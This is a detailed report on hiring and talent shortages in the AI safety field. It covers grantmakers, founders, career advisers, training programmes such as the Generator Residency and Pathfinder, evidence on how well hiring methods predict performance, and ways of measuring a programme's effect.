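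lukeprog accepts that founders are scarce too, but says that grantmakers can find more of them by spending more time searching, and have already had success outside their usual networks. The alternative is for the would-be grantmaker to become the founder. Buhl, a commenter who had done some incubator work, thought that founding one organisation oneself usually achieves more than getting other people to found two, because it is hard to pass on a vision and hard to find someone able who isn't already doing something as useful. Hazell, who wants more grantmakers, thinks that founding ambitious organisations is probably even more neglected.

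Funders could also choose project ideas separately from the people who will run them. *What's wrong with grantmaking* argues that the usual process favours applicants who can both devise a project and run it, though many people can do only one. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, accepts proposals from people who do not expect to carry them out. This approach could make it easier for a generalist who runs projects well but knows too little to choose one to become a founder.

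### Whether juniors can do the job

80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* says that grantmakers need at least a basic understanding of the field and ideally professional experience in it. Grantmakers have often started with less. Hazell's first full-time job after graduate school was at Coefficient Giving. lukeprog names four people, including Hazell, who joined during or soon after their studies and moved a great deal of money within 18 months. Another commenter pointed out that all four had been to Harvard or Oxford.

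Four successes chosen by their employer show that experience is not essential, but not how many junior hires would fail. One AI governance grantmaker, who had also started young, gave Zurek two reasons for hiring young people: experienced people in AI safety usually have something valuable to give up, and experienced outsiders do not always work out. The grantmaker also thought that years of political advocacy teach less than one might expect, because advocates rarely find out which of their actions worked.

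Junior grantmakers still need managers, and both Hazell and lukeprog say that people who can manage grantmakers are scarcer than other grantmakers. Hazell explained that a funder can check a junior researcher's work before using it, but a busy manager can't easily review a judgement about who deserves millions of dollars. A funder can therefore have many able young applicants and still be unable to hire them, like the research groups that turn away juniors for lack of supervisors.

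That may explain an episode that angered applicants. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving extended a deadline because it had received too few applications. By late June a rejected candidate had quoted an email in which Coefficient Giving said more than 1,500 people had applied. When someone asked why it did not hire the runner-up if its first choice declined, lukeprog replied that runners-up often fell below the hiring bar and managers' time was too scarce to lower it. The questioner later suggested hiring more managers.

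### The money still to come

The number of grantmakers has been growing, though from a very low base. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, went from 4 to 10 grantmakers in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled in the same period. Hazell estimates that Coefficient Giving's programme staff across all its work on catastrophic risks grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, or 26 to 36% a year. If the money available tripled every year, as one commenter imagined, and the number of grantmakers grew by 36% a year, each grantmaker would have to direct more than twice as much money as the year before.

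Many people expect funding to increase sharply. In May 2026 lukeprog wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to give or invest tens of billions of dollars in AI safety and governance over the next several years. Coefficient Giving alone expected to give about $1 billion in 2026 from its main donor. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which announces a public database of projects, expects billions from new donors and from AI company employees who become able to sell their shares. *Find funding fast*, which was written to recruit founders for a funding programme, tells them that "vast torrents" of money are already available from Anthropic employees and the OpenAI Foundation. Donors have not yet granted most of this money, and those whose wealth is in AI company shares may give much less if the shares fall.

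If even part of the money arrives, the field at its present size will struggle to use it. At an all-in cost of $250,000 a person, an extra $1 billion a year would pay for 4,000 more staff, which may be more people than AI safety now has. A few dozen new organisations a year, each with ten people, would employ only several hundred of them. The rest would have to join existing organisations, which would then need far more managers. Funders could instead spend much of the money on computing power or political campaigns, which need fewer permanent staff.

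## What career advisers recommend

Career advisers have taken up the case for generalists and brought it to a much larger audience. 80,000 Hours, which has more than 500,000 newsletter subscribers, gave far more attention during 2026 to people who would run AI safety organisations instead of doing research.

80,000 Hours had already recommended founding organisations for at least two years when Kidd complained in late 2025 that it got too little attention. *Founder of new projects tackling top problems* (Todd, 2023) describes finding a gap, working out how to fill it and building an organisation that can carry on without its founder. In January 2026, after talking to Kidd, 80,000 Hours told subscribers that the field lacked founders, fieldbuilders, communicators and executives. It said plenty of funding was available, especially for companies working on AI security and on understanding how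 models work. It also mentioned that it benefits from new organisations because they create posts for its job board.

The advice also shifted towards experienced people. In September 2025 Barnes told job-hunters they didn't need ten years' experience. Four months later 80,000 Hours asked for more mid-career professionals, because people who delegate work to AI will need experienced managers to oversee the results.

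Founding has changed less than the other paths. 80,000 Hours lists fieldbuilding among eight careers focused on AI but puts founding with the general ones, such as journalism, perhaps because founders work on every cause. Its advisers may favour founding more than this suggests. Sudhanshu Kasewa, who has advised about 1,400 people there, lists founders and grantmakers first among AI safety's shortages and operations, programme and communications staff last, though the list may not be in order of importance.

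### Whom each path suits

80,000 Hours recommends fieldbuilding to versatile people who are good with others and committed to reducing AI risk. It asks for no particular experience or credentials. It first suggests applying for jobs and fieldbuilding fellowships straight away. It also suggests that newcomers take a BlueDot course, follow newsletters and join a local group. People with more experience can teach on a course, organise a talk or start a part-time project. The main drawback is that fieldbuilders have less visible work to show, and moving from fieldbuilding into research or policy is harder than moving the other way.

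Part of the evidence is a rough calculation about BlueDot. 80,000 Hours reports that, of the 7,000 or more people BlueDot has reached, almost 1,000 work full-time in AI safety. If BlueDot made each of them about 10% more likely to join the field, 80,000 Hours credits it with about 100 careers, or 14 for each of its seven staff. The 10% is an assumption, and at 1% the credit would fall to fewer than one and a half careers per staff member. The figure of 1,000 is also hard to reconcile with 80,000 Hours' own estimate that just over a thousand people worked in the whole field in 2025. BlueDot is probably using a much broader definition of an AI safety role.

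The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship, but heard from only a few qualified people when it advertised for someone to help run the fellowship. This is stronger evidence than most such comparisons because the same employer placed both adverts at about the same time. However, the first figure counts all applicants, while the second counts only qualified ones.

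The requirements for senior operators are much stiffer. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* describes an ideal candidate who has led operations while an organisation grew from a handful of staff to 30, or from 30 to 100, and who also knows AI safety well. 80,000 Hours defends employers who reject experienced applicants for lack of context, arguing that senior operators sometimes have to stand in for the leader, that people work better when they believe in the mission, and that busy teams have little time to teach. The last reason is the weakest, since some organisations now run reading groups and mentoring for new staff. Narrower jobs, such as building an HR system, require less.

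The suggested first steps are to speak to an adviser, read, go to conferences, write about AI safety in public and apply for jobs before feeling ready. Several hiring managers told 80,000 Hours that short contracts were an underused way for employers and candidates to try each other out. 80,000 Hours' call for deep knowledge of the field is in some tension with its view that busy professionals often need a way to learn about it in hours rather than weeks.

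80,000 Hours cites two surveys, one of its own and one by a grantmaker, in which employers had the most trouble filling senior management and operations posts. In its 2025 survey of 38 leaders, as Barnes summarised it, chiefs of staff were hard to find, but so were people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and Europeans who knew the field.

Grantmaking has the highest bar for entry. 80,000 Hours thinks it suits people who know AI safety and are good judges of people and plans, including investors, managers and recruiters. The organisation suggests that they first take another job in the field, perhaps as a grantmaker's assistant, and practise by reading Effective Altruism Funds' published reports and asking what they would want to know before renewing a grant. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Probably Good, another careers organisation, also treats grantmaking as something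 people move into from other careers. The junior hires at Coefficient Giving are exceptions.

None of this advice independently confirms what funders and training programmes say. Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' main funder, and a former Coefficient Giving employee wrote the grantmaking review and discloses both facts. Bergal and Topaz commented on drafts of the fieldbuilding review, which also cites their work.

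### Other advisers and their results

Several smaller organisations advise people who already have careers. Their published results are hard to compare because the organisations count different things and few report how many people they failed to help.

| Adviser | Whom it serves | What it offers generalists | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | Students to senior professionals | Advice calls, a job board and headhunting | About 181 newly reported hires through the job board |
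| High Impact Professionals | Experienced professionals, for all causes | A six-week programme and a directory of candidates | 76 career changes among 359 people who finished the programme |
| Successif | Mid-career and senior professionals | Repeated one-to-one advice | More than 400 sessions with over 200 people; no placement rate readily available |
| BlueDot Impact | Newcomers and career changers | Courses and events | Nearly 1,000 of more than 7,000 people now in the field |
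| Probably Good | People considering work on any cause | General career guidance | None readily available |
| Consultants for Impact | Experienced professionals, particularly consultants | Career advice and events | None readily available |

High Impact Professionals provides the most useful figure because it includes people who finished the programme and did not change careers. Of everyone who finished, 76 people (21%) changed careers, and another 167 were taking what the organisation considers concrete steps, such as skilled volunteering. The share who entered AI safety must be lower than 21%, because the 76 include people who founded charities or joined global health organisations such as the Malaria Consortium. Some would have changed careers without the programme, and some recent participants may still do so. High Impact Professionals estimates that it supported more than 50 career changes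 in 2025 alone. Its directory had led to 12 confirmed hires by an earlier count, though the organisation expected that others had gone unreported.

The job board figures come from 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for late 2025. 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organisations, and 45 gave usable answers about where their best candidates came from. About 21% of those candidates had come through the board. This figure covers every kind of job and doesn't show how many of these people would have found the advert elsewhere.

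Successif is franker than most about how hard it is to change careers, and its *Challenges from career transitions* (July 2025) tells people to expect obstacles. *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, BlueDot Impact's announcement of an online panel, calls generalists the field's biggest shortage but says that the way in is largely informal and depends on referrals and knowing the community. The panellists' careers show two ways in. Helena Tran founded an AI safety group at the University of California, Irvine, and became a programme manager at Constellation. Joping Chai joined Apollo Research from outside the field, after working in consulting, online retail and Singapore's public service.

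### What a person adds by taking a job

If someone else would have taken a job, the person who gets it adds only the difference in value between the two. Advisers call this replaceability. Suppose a programme manager would add ten units of value a year and the runner-up nine. Hiring the first person adds one unit a year, or all ten if the employer would otherwise have left the post empty.

However, 80,000 Hours points out in its older guide to operations that the runner-up can now work somewhere else. Suppose the runner-up fills a second post that would have stayed empty and adds seven units there. The field then gets 17 units instead of nine, so the first person's arrival adds eight. If there is no second post and the runner-up leaves AI safety, that arrival adds only one. A shortage therefore makes an extra qualified person more valuable, even when their employer had another good candidate.

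People should also subtract the value of what they would have done otherwise. An operator who leaves another AI safety organisation may leave a post there unfilled, whereas one who comes from a retailer leaves no gap in the field. Estimates that effective altruism leaders gave in 2024 imply that a first-choice senior hire contributes about a third of the post's value, plus the value of whatever the runner-up does elsewhere.

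Grantmakers face the same problem with the projects they fund. A grant achieves little if another funder would have made it a week later, and a project that nobody has funded may have been turned down for good reasons. 80,000 Hours replies that promising projects often go unnoticed and can fail if funding is delayed. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient Giving describes a grant that let two researchers leave a major AI lab and start an organisation. Both had other offers, and Brewer thinks a slower funder would probably have lost them.

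A shortage makes being hired more valuable, but it doesn't make an unqualified applicant more likely to be hired. Someone with a 2% chance of getting a job where they would add eight units of value can expect to add 0.16 units. With a 20% chance of getting a job where they would add one unit, they can expect to add slightly more, 0.2 units.

### A graduate and an operations director

Someone who wants to work in AI safety could apply for a research fellowship, join a programme for generalists, apply directly for jobs or start a project, whether they are a graduate who runs a university AI safety group or a director of operations with 15 years in industry.

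| Option | Main cost | Published odds | What a failure teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research fellowship | Applications, then usually three to six paid months | Often under 3%; 5.7% at MATS in summer 2026 | Little after an early rejection; after a placement, whether research suits the person |
| Generalist programme | Six weeks to three months | No admission rate readily available; 21% of those who finished High Impact Professionals' course changed career | How the field works and who is in it |
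| Direct applications | A few hours per post, and many more in the later stages | 2 to 3% for operations posts at MATS; few other employers publish a figure | Which skills fall short, if the employer gives feedback |
| Starting a project | Evenings, savings or a grant | None | Whether anyone wanted it, with some work to show afterwards |

A research fellowship is the most familiar option for the graduate. If six programmes each accepted 3% of applicants at random, someone who applied to all six would have a 17% chance of at least one place. Selection isn't random, so a strong researcher would have a better chance and most people a worse one. A placement also builds context that would help in a later operations job. People move more easily from research to fieldbuilding than back, so a graduate who can't decide has a reason to try research first.

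But the graduate has already done some fieldbuilding, and most competitors for a generalist job have not. The average applicant in a pool of 500 has a 0.2% chance, but if the employer considers only five qualified and the graduate is one of them, the graduate's chance is 20%. Running a successful group could put a recent graduate among those five, as it apparently did for Tran. Employers who can't find experienced people with enough context often promote junior staff instead. One expert told 80,000 Hours that they would accept several fewer years of management experience in a candidate who could stand in for the organisation's leaders on questions of strategy.

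The graduate should probably apply first for junior programme jobs and for Kairos and Constellation's residency for generalists. A research fellowship makes sense if research appeals for its own sake. The project that would take the fewest resources is something more ambitious with the existing group, such as a regional conference. If none of this leads to a job within a year, the leaders Barnes surveyed sensibly suggested getting operations experience at a start-up.

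By contrast, most research fellowships would reject the director for lack of research skills, though Halcyon's projects at MATS are an exception for people with a background in recruiting or human resources. The residency is mainly for people early in their careers. High Impact Professionals' six-week programme is a better fit, and 80,000 Hours also mentions a four-day accelerator at the Centre for Effective Altruism.

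No published figure shows how often experienced outsiders get into AI safety. The closest evidence is *New talent is coming to AI safety*. Its interviewees had about as much experience as the director and found the change unusually hard, though frustrated people were probably more likely to come forward. Because the odds are unknown, the director should keep the cost of failure low. Someone on $200,000 who resigns and searches for nine months gives up $150,000 in pay. Searching for five hours a week while still employed takes about 195 hours over the same period and costs no salary. A short contract with an AI safety organisation would teach the director more than another course and give the employer better evidence than a CV.

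Founding an organisation is the riskiest choice for the director. 80,000 Hours thinks that people who have scaled organisations may make good founders, but only if they also understand the field well. A director who doesn't could look for a co-founder who does. Even then, the director might spend a year's savings on a project before finding out that nobody needed it, while the graduate could make the same mistake and lose only a few weekends.

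### Whether broad appeals do harm

Critics object that appeals for talent send people into long, expensive searches for jobs that few of them will get. The January newsletter told half a million subscribers that they didn't have to be a perfect fit to make a big difference. If one in 1,000 responded by looking for an operations job, 500 more people would compete for posts that often already attract hundreds of applicants. 80,000 Hours acknowledged a similar problem in 2018, when it warned against loose talk of talent gaps.

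Its own figures partly support the critics. The organisations in its late 2025 survey reported more low-quality candidates from the job board than in 2024. Their median satisfaction with the board was still eight out of ten, so the extra applications did not bother them much. But the survey did not cover unsuccessful applicants, and applicants do most of the work in a crowded hiring round.

80,000 Hours accepts that fieldbuilders can steer people into work that is worse than their other options, or put them off entirely. It thinks such cases are much rarer than good outcomes, because most people think harder about their careers and ignore advice that doesn't suit them. It also concedes that people who never get involved are hard to survey. So are those who search for a year and give up, which means advisers are likely to hear about more of the successes than the failures.

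Another reply is that many capable people still underrate themselves or remain unknown to employers. In an advert for someone to run its candidate database, 80,000 Hours (2026) reported that roughly half of those hired through its headhunting searches had never been in the database. This is a good reason to search more widely but a weaker one for a mass appeal, because a headhunter can approach 100 operations directors without asking each of them to apply.

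Kasewa argues that job-seekers mostly fail because they can't demonstrate the qualities employers want, such as good judgement and an understanding of the field. A commenter asked how anyone could do that without spending far too long building a reputation. Kasewa agreed that it could take time and pointed to a colleague's advice on getting into AI safety in three months, though some candidates have searched for far longer.

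A different commenter told Kasewa that the field has enough talent and money, but that funders spend the money badly. The commenter wrote that funders give tens of millions of dollars to fellowships and training programmes but too little to organisations that could employ the graduates. The commenter said they could build a team of 30 to 50 people working on advocacy, communications or threat analysis with $10 million, which is a plausible figure of about $200,000 to $330,000 a person. Kasewa replied that funders seem to give a new project one or two rounds of money and then continue only if it has results, and that this is not obviously wrong.

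If the commenter is right, encouraging more people to apply will mainly increase competition for the same jobs until funders pay for more. The appeals make most sense for people who already have nearly everything employers ask for, such as an operations director who has read about AI risk for years. Someone with none of these qualifications needs to know the odds of being hired, and could reasonably decide in advance how many months and how much money to spend before stopping.

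## Programmes and hiring methods meant to close the gap

Appeals for more applicants achieve little if people cannot acquire what employers ask for. Several organisations started programmes for generalists in 2026, though most are too recent to have results. Other people want to change how employers choose staff, which would cost less, and psychologists have studied some of the hiring methods for decades.

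### The Generator Residency

The most direct response to the claimed shortage is the Generator Residency, which Kairos and Constellation announced in the April 2026 post that made their case for generalists. They planned for 15 to 30 residents to work at Constellation's Berkeley office from 15 June to 28 August. Residents received $6,000 a month plus housing and travel.

Residents were to spend the first few weeks meeting people in the field and pitching their own projects. They would then work on a project, alone or in a group, with a budget and advice from people at organisations such as Redwood Research and METR. Seminars would cover current research and policy work and the gaps in it. Afterwards the organisers would help residents find jobs, turn their projects into new organisations or hand the projects to existing ones. Some residents could stay for three more months. The announcement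 describes the projects as lasting roughly three months, but the whole residency lasted 11 weeks. A resident who took three weeks to choose a project had eight weeks to complete it, unless they got an extension.

Twenty-seven people took part, near the top of the planned range. Kairos and Constellation's *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes their work. Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton organised a three-day workshop in September for experienced professionals considering AI safety. Chanden Climaco helped arrange a weekend for 40 top competitive debaters to hear about AI risk. Vy Tran looked into placing full-time organisers with promising university groups.

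By a rough count, about two thirds of the 25 residents named in the post mainly recruited, trained or placed other people. Only a few did an operator's work inside an existing team. Matt Handzel was chief of staff to Jeff Alstott and spent most of the time recruiting for an organisation Alstott was starting. Eliana Du was chief of staff to Nicole Ross at Constellation, where Du's work included email and the search for a chief executive. Andrew Wei worked on recruiting and strategy at METR.

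The residency therefore seems to have trained more fieldbuilders than operators. Its design may explain this, because someone who has to invent a project in a few weeks can more easily set up a workshop than create a job running somebody else's organisation. The residents who joined a team probably did work closer to the roles that employers say they can't fill, and an employer saw them do it.

Kairos and Constellation hope to place a majority of job-seeking residents in full-time roles at "impactful organizations" within 12 months, by the end of August 2027. They do not seem to have published any placements or the number of applicants. They are inviting interest in future cohorts but have given no dates.

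The target is easier to meet than it sounds. If nine of the 27 residents return to university or continue their own projects, placing ten of the other 18 would count as a majority, though it is only 37% of the cohort. Some residents would also have found jobs without the programme. One was already co-president of Stanford's AI safety group, a common starting point for these jobs.

Kairos and Constellation designed the residency mainly for junior people. Ochotnicka, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, called it a fantastic first step but wanted something for people with decades of experience who can't move to California for 6 to 12 weeks.

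### Other programmes for people who run things

Constellation's Astra Fellowship, which had two fieldbuilders in early 2026, lasts five months and pays $8,400 a month. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* lists two streams, one for machine learning research and one for strategy and governance, but Constellation also describes the programme as open to fieldbuilding projects. The strategy stream may produce some grantmakers, since 13 of its 34 listed mentors work at Coefficient Giving. More than 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full time in AI safety, but Constellation does not say how many work as managers or organisers.

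Pathfinder, a semester-long fellowship for students who run university AI safety groups, reaches people much earlier. Kairos launched it in July 2025 to replace an Open Philanthropy funding scheme and its own mentoring scheme. Each group gets $500 to start with, then a budget that the fellows draw up with a mentor. The mentor, usually an experienced organiser, also advises them on their plans. Pathfinder also runs workshops on skills such as campus outreach and leading a course in person. In autumn 2025 it had 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries, according to Kairos's *Accelerating AI safety talent at scale*.

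It has since grown to more than 100 organisers a semester, according to Kairos (2026), which also announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for the next two years. Kairos counted about 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after one of its programmes. An AI agent looked up what past participants were doing, and staff then checked each case by hand. Kairos calls the figure conservative, but it covers every Kairos programme, including the research programme SPAR, and does not show how many of the 80 became operators or fieldbuilders. Kairos trained more than 600 people in roughly its first year, so the 80 are at most about 13% of participants. Many of the others are presumably still students.

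MATS opened a Founding and Field-Building track in autumn 2026. Fellows build a new organisation or programme with weekly guidance from people who have done it before, and may get an extension of 6 to 12 months. The first intake ran from 28 September to 4 December and has only just finished. Its fellows received $5,000 a month, which the *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* offered to all fellows. The next intake will run from 19 January to 10 April 2027 and pay $6,400 a month.

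The entry requirements can be demanding. In MATS's *Founding and Field-Building* track, one mentor asks for either impressive experience elsewhere, such as five years at a top consultancy with unusually fast promotion, or a strong record in AI safety operations, such as leading a research fellowship. Someone who has led a fellowship could already apply for many of the posts that employers find hardest to fill. For them, the track is a way to become a founder, and it may take an operator away from an existing team.

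Gen Stream, a one-week course in London for about 15 junior generalists, accepts people with much less experience. Participants do an individual work trial on the second day, interview people at AI safety organisations about their problems, and then work in small teams on one of those problems. They leave with assessed work to show employers. Its founders are early-career generalists who think the Generator Residency leaves out beginners and most people in Britain and the European Union. Kairos reports that a pilot took place. The next cohort has no dates yet, and the organisers warn that it may not run if too few suitable people are interested.

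People who already manage others have had very little training. Joe Hajj, another Generator resident, interviewed more than ten AI safety managers and found that new managers mostly learn by trial and error. He then began a pilot series of management workshops with an adviser, Max Dalton. The project is small, but it addresses the shortage of supervisors that MATS found in late 2025 more directly than the larger programmes do. Each manager who learnt to supervise one more person well could allow an employer to take on another junior.

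| Programme | Length and intake | What participants mainly gain | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator Residency | 11 weeks; 27 people | A project of their own and contacts in Berkeley | No placement figures |
| Astra | Five months; two fieldbuilders in early 2026 | Mentoring and contacts | Over 80% of the first cohort in AI safety, all tracks together |
| Pathfinder | One semester; over 100 organisers | Money, mentoring and practice at running a group | About 80 people placed by all Kairos programmes together |
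| MATS founding track | 10 weeks, and 12 from January 2027 | Guidance in starting something | First intake has just ended |
| Gen Stream | One week; about 15 people | Assessed samples of work | None published |
| Lifland and Brinton's workshop | Three days | Introductions and knowledge of the field | None published |

Training programmes also need people to run them, so in the short run the effort to train more generalists adds to the demand for them. Kairos grew from three staff in January 2026 to 12 by the time of its funding announcement, and aimed for 18 by the end of the year. It was advertising ten roles, and paid up to $200,000 for generalists and $270,000 for senior staff in the San Francisco Bay Area.

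### Knowledge, credentials and contacts

A programme can help candidates only if it gives them what they lack. Candidates rejected for not understanding the field need to learn about it. Those whose ability employers can't recognise need a credential, such as a finished project that employers can judge. If employers hire mainly through friends, outsiders need contacts more than knowledge or credentials.

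The Generator Residency offers all of these. That is good for residents but makes it harder to learn which part works. The jobs residents get will provide a clue. If most go to organisations where they worked or had a mentor, employers probably relied on having seen their work. If employers also start hiring residents they had never met, the residency has become a useful credential or has taught residents what they were missing.

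A week is too short to teach much about AI safety, so Gen Stream mostly offers a credential, whose value depends on whether employers trust the people who assess the work. Even a credential from a well-known programme may not be enough. In its call for Astra applicants, Constellation wrote that the organisations it hosts want strategic thinking and initiative, and that candidates from established programmes often don't have enough of these for full-time jobs.

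Kairos is more optimistic about juniors. It now estimates that its most promising participants, perhaps only the top tenth of people in SPAR and the top 30% in Pathfinder, need five to nine months to become useful, compared with its earlier estimate of one to three years. Kairos attributes the change mainly to urgency, with more people leaving university or well-paid jobs to work on AI safety. Some able people therefore now move quickly, but the training itself may not have become faster, and they may not be ready for senior posts.

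### How well tests and interviews predict performance

Employers who reject hundreds of applicants could also improve how they choose. Besides work tests, they can use paid trials, in which candidates do real work for days or weeks, and structured interviews, in which interviewers ask every candidate the same questions and score the answers against criteria set beforehand.

Psychologists judge these methods by the correlation between candidates' scores and their later performance, usually as rated by a manager. A correlation of 0 means the scores are useless, and 1 means they rank people perfectly. In 1998 an influential review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put work tests at 0.54, structured interviews at 0.51 and unstructured interviews at 0.38. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues published lower figures in the Journal of Applied Psychology: 0.33 for work tests, 0.42 for structured interviews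 and 0.19 for unstructured ones.

Much of the difference comes from a statistical correction. Employers see only how the people they hired perform, and those people mostly scored well, which makes a test look less useful than it is. Researchers had therefore adjusted their results upwards. Sackett and colleagues argued that these adjustments were often too large, because many studies tested existing employees who had been hired without that test. In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth replied in 2023 that some correction is still justified in such studies, so the true figures may be higher. Both reviews still rank structured interviews well above unstructured ones.

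A correlation of 0.3 to 0.4 is useful, but many predictions based on it will be wrong. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen candidates will be the better performer about 60 to 63 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss.

The gain is larger with more candidates. If an employer gives 20 people a work test with a correlation of 0.33 and hires the top scorer, that person will on average perform at about the 73rd percentile of the group. With a perfect test, the hire would be at about the 97th. With only ten people tested, the hire would still be at the 69th percentile, so the second ten tests add little. One technology professional told the two job-seekers that the best hiring processes they had seen made an offer to the first candidate who met every requirement. These numbers give that practice some support, especially where the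 post stays empty during the search.

Combining selection methods usually improves hiring more than testing more people does. If scores on a work test and a structured interview correlate with each other at 0.3, using both raises the correlation with job performance to about 0.47. Further stages tend to measure the same qualities again, so the eight-stage process that one candidate went through was probably no more accurate than a good three-stage process.

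In the 2022 review, years of work experience barely predicted performance, with a correlation below 0.1. Such studies mostly compare people whom an employer had already judged fit for the same job, so the result doesn't mean that a new graduate could run operations for 50 people. But it does suggest that employers should test for judgement directly instead of counting years.

None of these figures comes from AI safety organisations, and most of the studies predate AI tools that can complete a take-home test. Employers can still use take-home tests by letting candidates use AI and then asking them in person to defend their decisions.

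### References and trials

Employers rely heavily on references, but ordinary ones give them little information. One person told MATS in late 2025 that "every professor says their students are brilliant". Employers wanted a standardised evaluation from mentors whose standards they knew, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. A version for operators could cover whether the person finished what they started and noticed problems before their manager did.

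Such references would become less useful if mentors exaggerated to help their fellows get jobs. To discourage this, a programme could ask each mentor to rank a fellow against everyone they had supervised, and compare the rankings with the fellows' performance a year later. References also favour people who already know the right referees. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream* asks applicants for at least two references and encourages them to include one from someone in Constellation's network where possible.

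Some of the employers MATS interviewed wanted four-week trials meant only to identify good people. They thought this would let them assess four or five times as many candidates as a three-month fellowship, although the shorter length alone would only triple the number. Employers also complained that three months is often too short to tell independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. A month may be enough to see whether a generalist can run an event or a hiring round, but it will rarely show whether they can choose the right programme to run.

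### Sharing candidates and assessments

When a programme rejects a good applicant, other employers often never hear of that person. *Someone needs to fix talent in AI Safety, Please* (2026), by the director of the Frame Fellowship, describes how organisations share applicants now. The director asks someone at another organisation for its list of applicants who agreed to be contacted, searches the list by hand and copies the promising names into another system. Those people must then apply to Frame and answer some of the same questions again.

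Kairos is building a shared database called Talent Commons to replace this. Organisations contribute what they know about applicants and participants who have consented, and anyone hiring can search the database. Candidates can see their profiles, add to them or leave the database. MATS and Constellation are working with Kairos on a pilot. 80,000 Hours plans its own data-sharing arrangements with fellowships and training programmes.

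The database could be most useful for referring people who narrowly missed a place. In MATS's summer 2026 round, for example, mentors ranked 63 more people than received offers. It may help less with operations posts, because if each attracts only zero to five qualified people, employers will have few good runners-up to refer. But if employers keep finding one another's rejected candidates worth hiring, selection contributes more to the shortage than Kairos and Constellation suggested.

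Sharing screening results between employers can also spread mistakes. Suppose a suitable person has an 80% chance of passing any one employer's first screen. If three employers judge independently, the chance that all of them reject this person is 0.8%, but if they all rely on a single verdict, it is 20%. A shared record should therefore contain the person's work and separate scores instead of one overall rating, and should let candidates replace old results.

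Clearer job descriptions would cost almost nothing. Five of the people whom the job-seekers interviewed had seen adverts in which an employer combined several jobs to cover all its unmet needs. Four said that AI safety organisations used different terms from other industries, so specialists could not find or understand the adverts. Common job titles would help with the mismatch in terms. Combined jobs are harder to fix, since an organisation with eight staff may need someone to do three jobs and have money for only one salary.

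Rejected applicants mostly want to know why. Spending ten minutes on feedback for each of 500 applicants would take more than 80 hours, but doing so for only 20 finalists would take just over three. One organisation sends everyone else a summary of the common reasons for rejection at each stage, which seems a sensible compromise. Employers could also include links to courses and advisers. A grantmaker who commented on Roman's *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* got detailed feedback from Coefficient Giving but no suggestions about where to learn more. A college friend who worked there sent some suggestions, and the grantmaker later took a BlueDot course. Another commenter had seen some organisations start including such links.

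A more ambitious proposal is a single assessment that many employers would accept. One interviewee suggested learning from the US government's former Presidential Management Fellowship. Graduates in any subject took a national assessment of whether they could write, analyse a problem, recommend a solution and communicate it. Federal agencies could then hire those who passed into two-year paid positions, during which the agency and the fellow found out whether they suited each other.

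AI safety could adopt the assessment more easily than the rest. If 500 people each spend four hours applying to each of five employers, they spend 10,000 hours. One shared four-hour test would take them 2,000. Each employer could then judge commitment and knowledge of the field for itself, so employers wouldn't have to agree on how much alignment a job requires. MATS already does something similar on a small scale, with a general application followed by evaluations for particular tracks and mentors. Kairos hopes that Talent Commons will eventually support a unified application for research programmes.

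The hard part of a shared test would be getting employers to trust the result. Federal agencies belonged to one government, whereas AI safety organisations are independent and disagree about what makes a good candidate. Applicants would also have a single test to practise for. It would make most sense as a replacement for the first screen, and a few employers could try it without waiting for the rest. Meanwhile, some organisations are giving hiring to specialists. GovAI's *Hiring Specialist* advertises for someone to manage its hiring rounds from outreach to offer and evaluate many of the candidates.

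### How to measure a programme's effect

Training programmes often judge their results by what participants say about themselves. ARENA, which teaches technical AI safety skills, asked people to rate their own competence before and after a course. Their ratings rose, which suggests that they learnt something, but the ratings can't show whether the course changed their careers. Kairos argues that many of its successful participants had no contact with any other AI safety programme, but they might still have found one without Kairos.

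The people a programme narrowly rejects are a better comparison. They wanted the same thing and were nearly as strong, so a large difference in what happens to them later is probably due to the programme. Suppose that after a year, 60% of Generator residents and 40% of the applicants who just missed a place have generalist jobs in AI safety. About 16 of the 27 residents would then have such jobs, but only about five of them would have those jobs because of the programme.

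One cohort is too small to establish this. With 27 people in each group, a measured difference of 20 percentage points would be consistent with anything from a slightly harmful effect to a gain of about 46 points. Reliably detecting a 20-point effect would take close to 100 people in each group, or about four cohorts. Several programmes could reach that number sooner by pooling their results, if they agreed on what counts as a generalist job.

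The applicants a programme accepts still differ a little from those it ranked lower, because it preferred them. Filling the last few places by lottery would remove that difference. If selectors can't separate ten applicants for five places, drawing lots is no less fair than guessing, and the five who miss out are a proper control group. Some of them will join another programme instead, so the comparison would show what this programme adds beyond the existing ones.

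Tracking rejected applicants need not take much extra work. Kairos already uses an AI agent and manual checks to find out where its participants work, and could do the same for rejected applicants who consent. It would have to record its ranking of applicants before making offers, and include the people it can't find in its results. It would still need to ask employers about their second choices to learn whether its placements enlarged the field.
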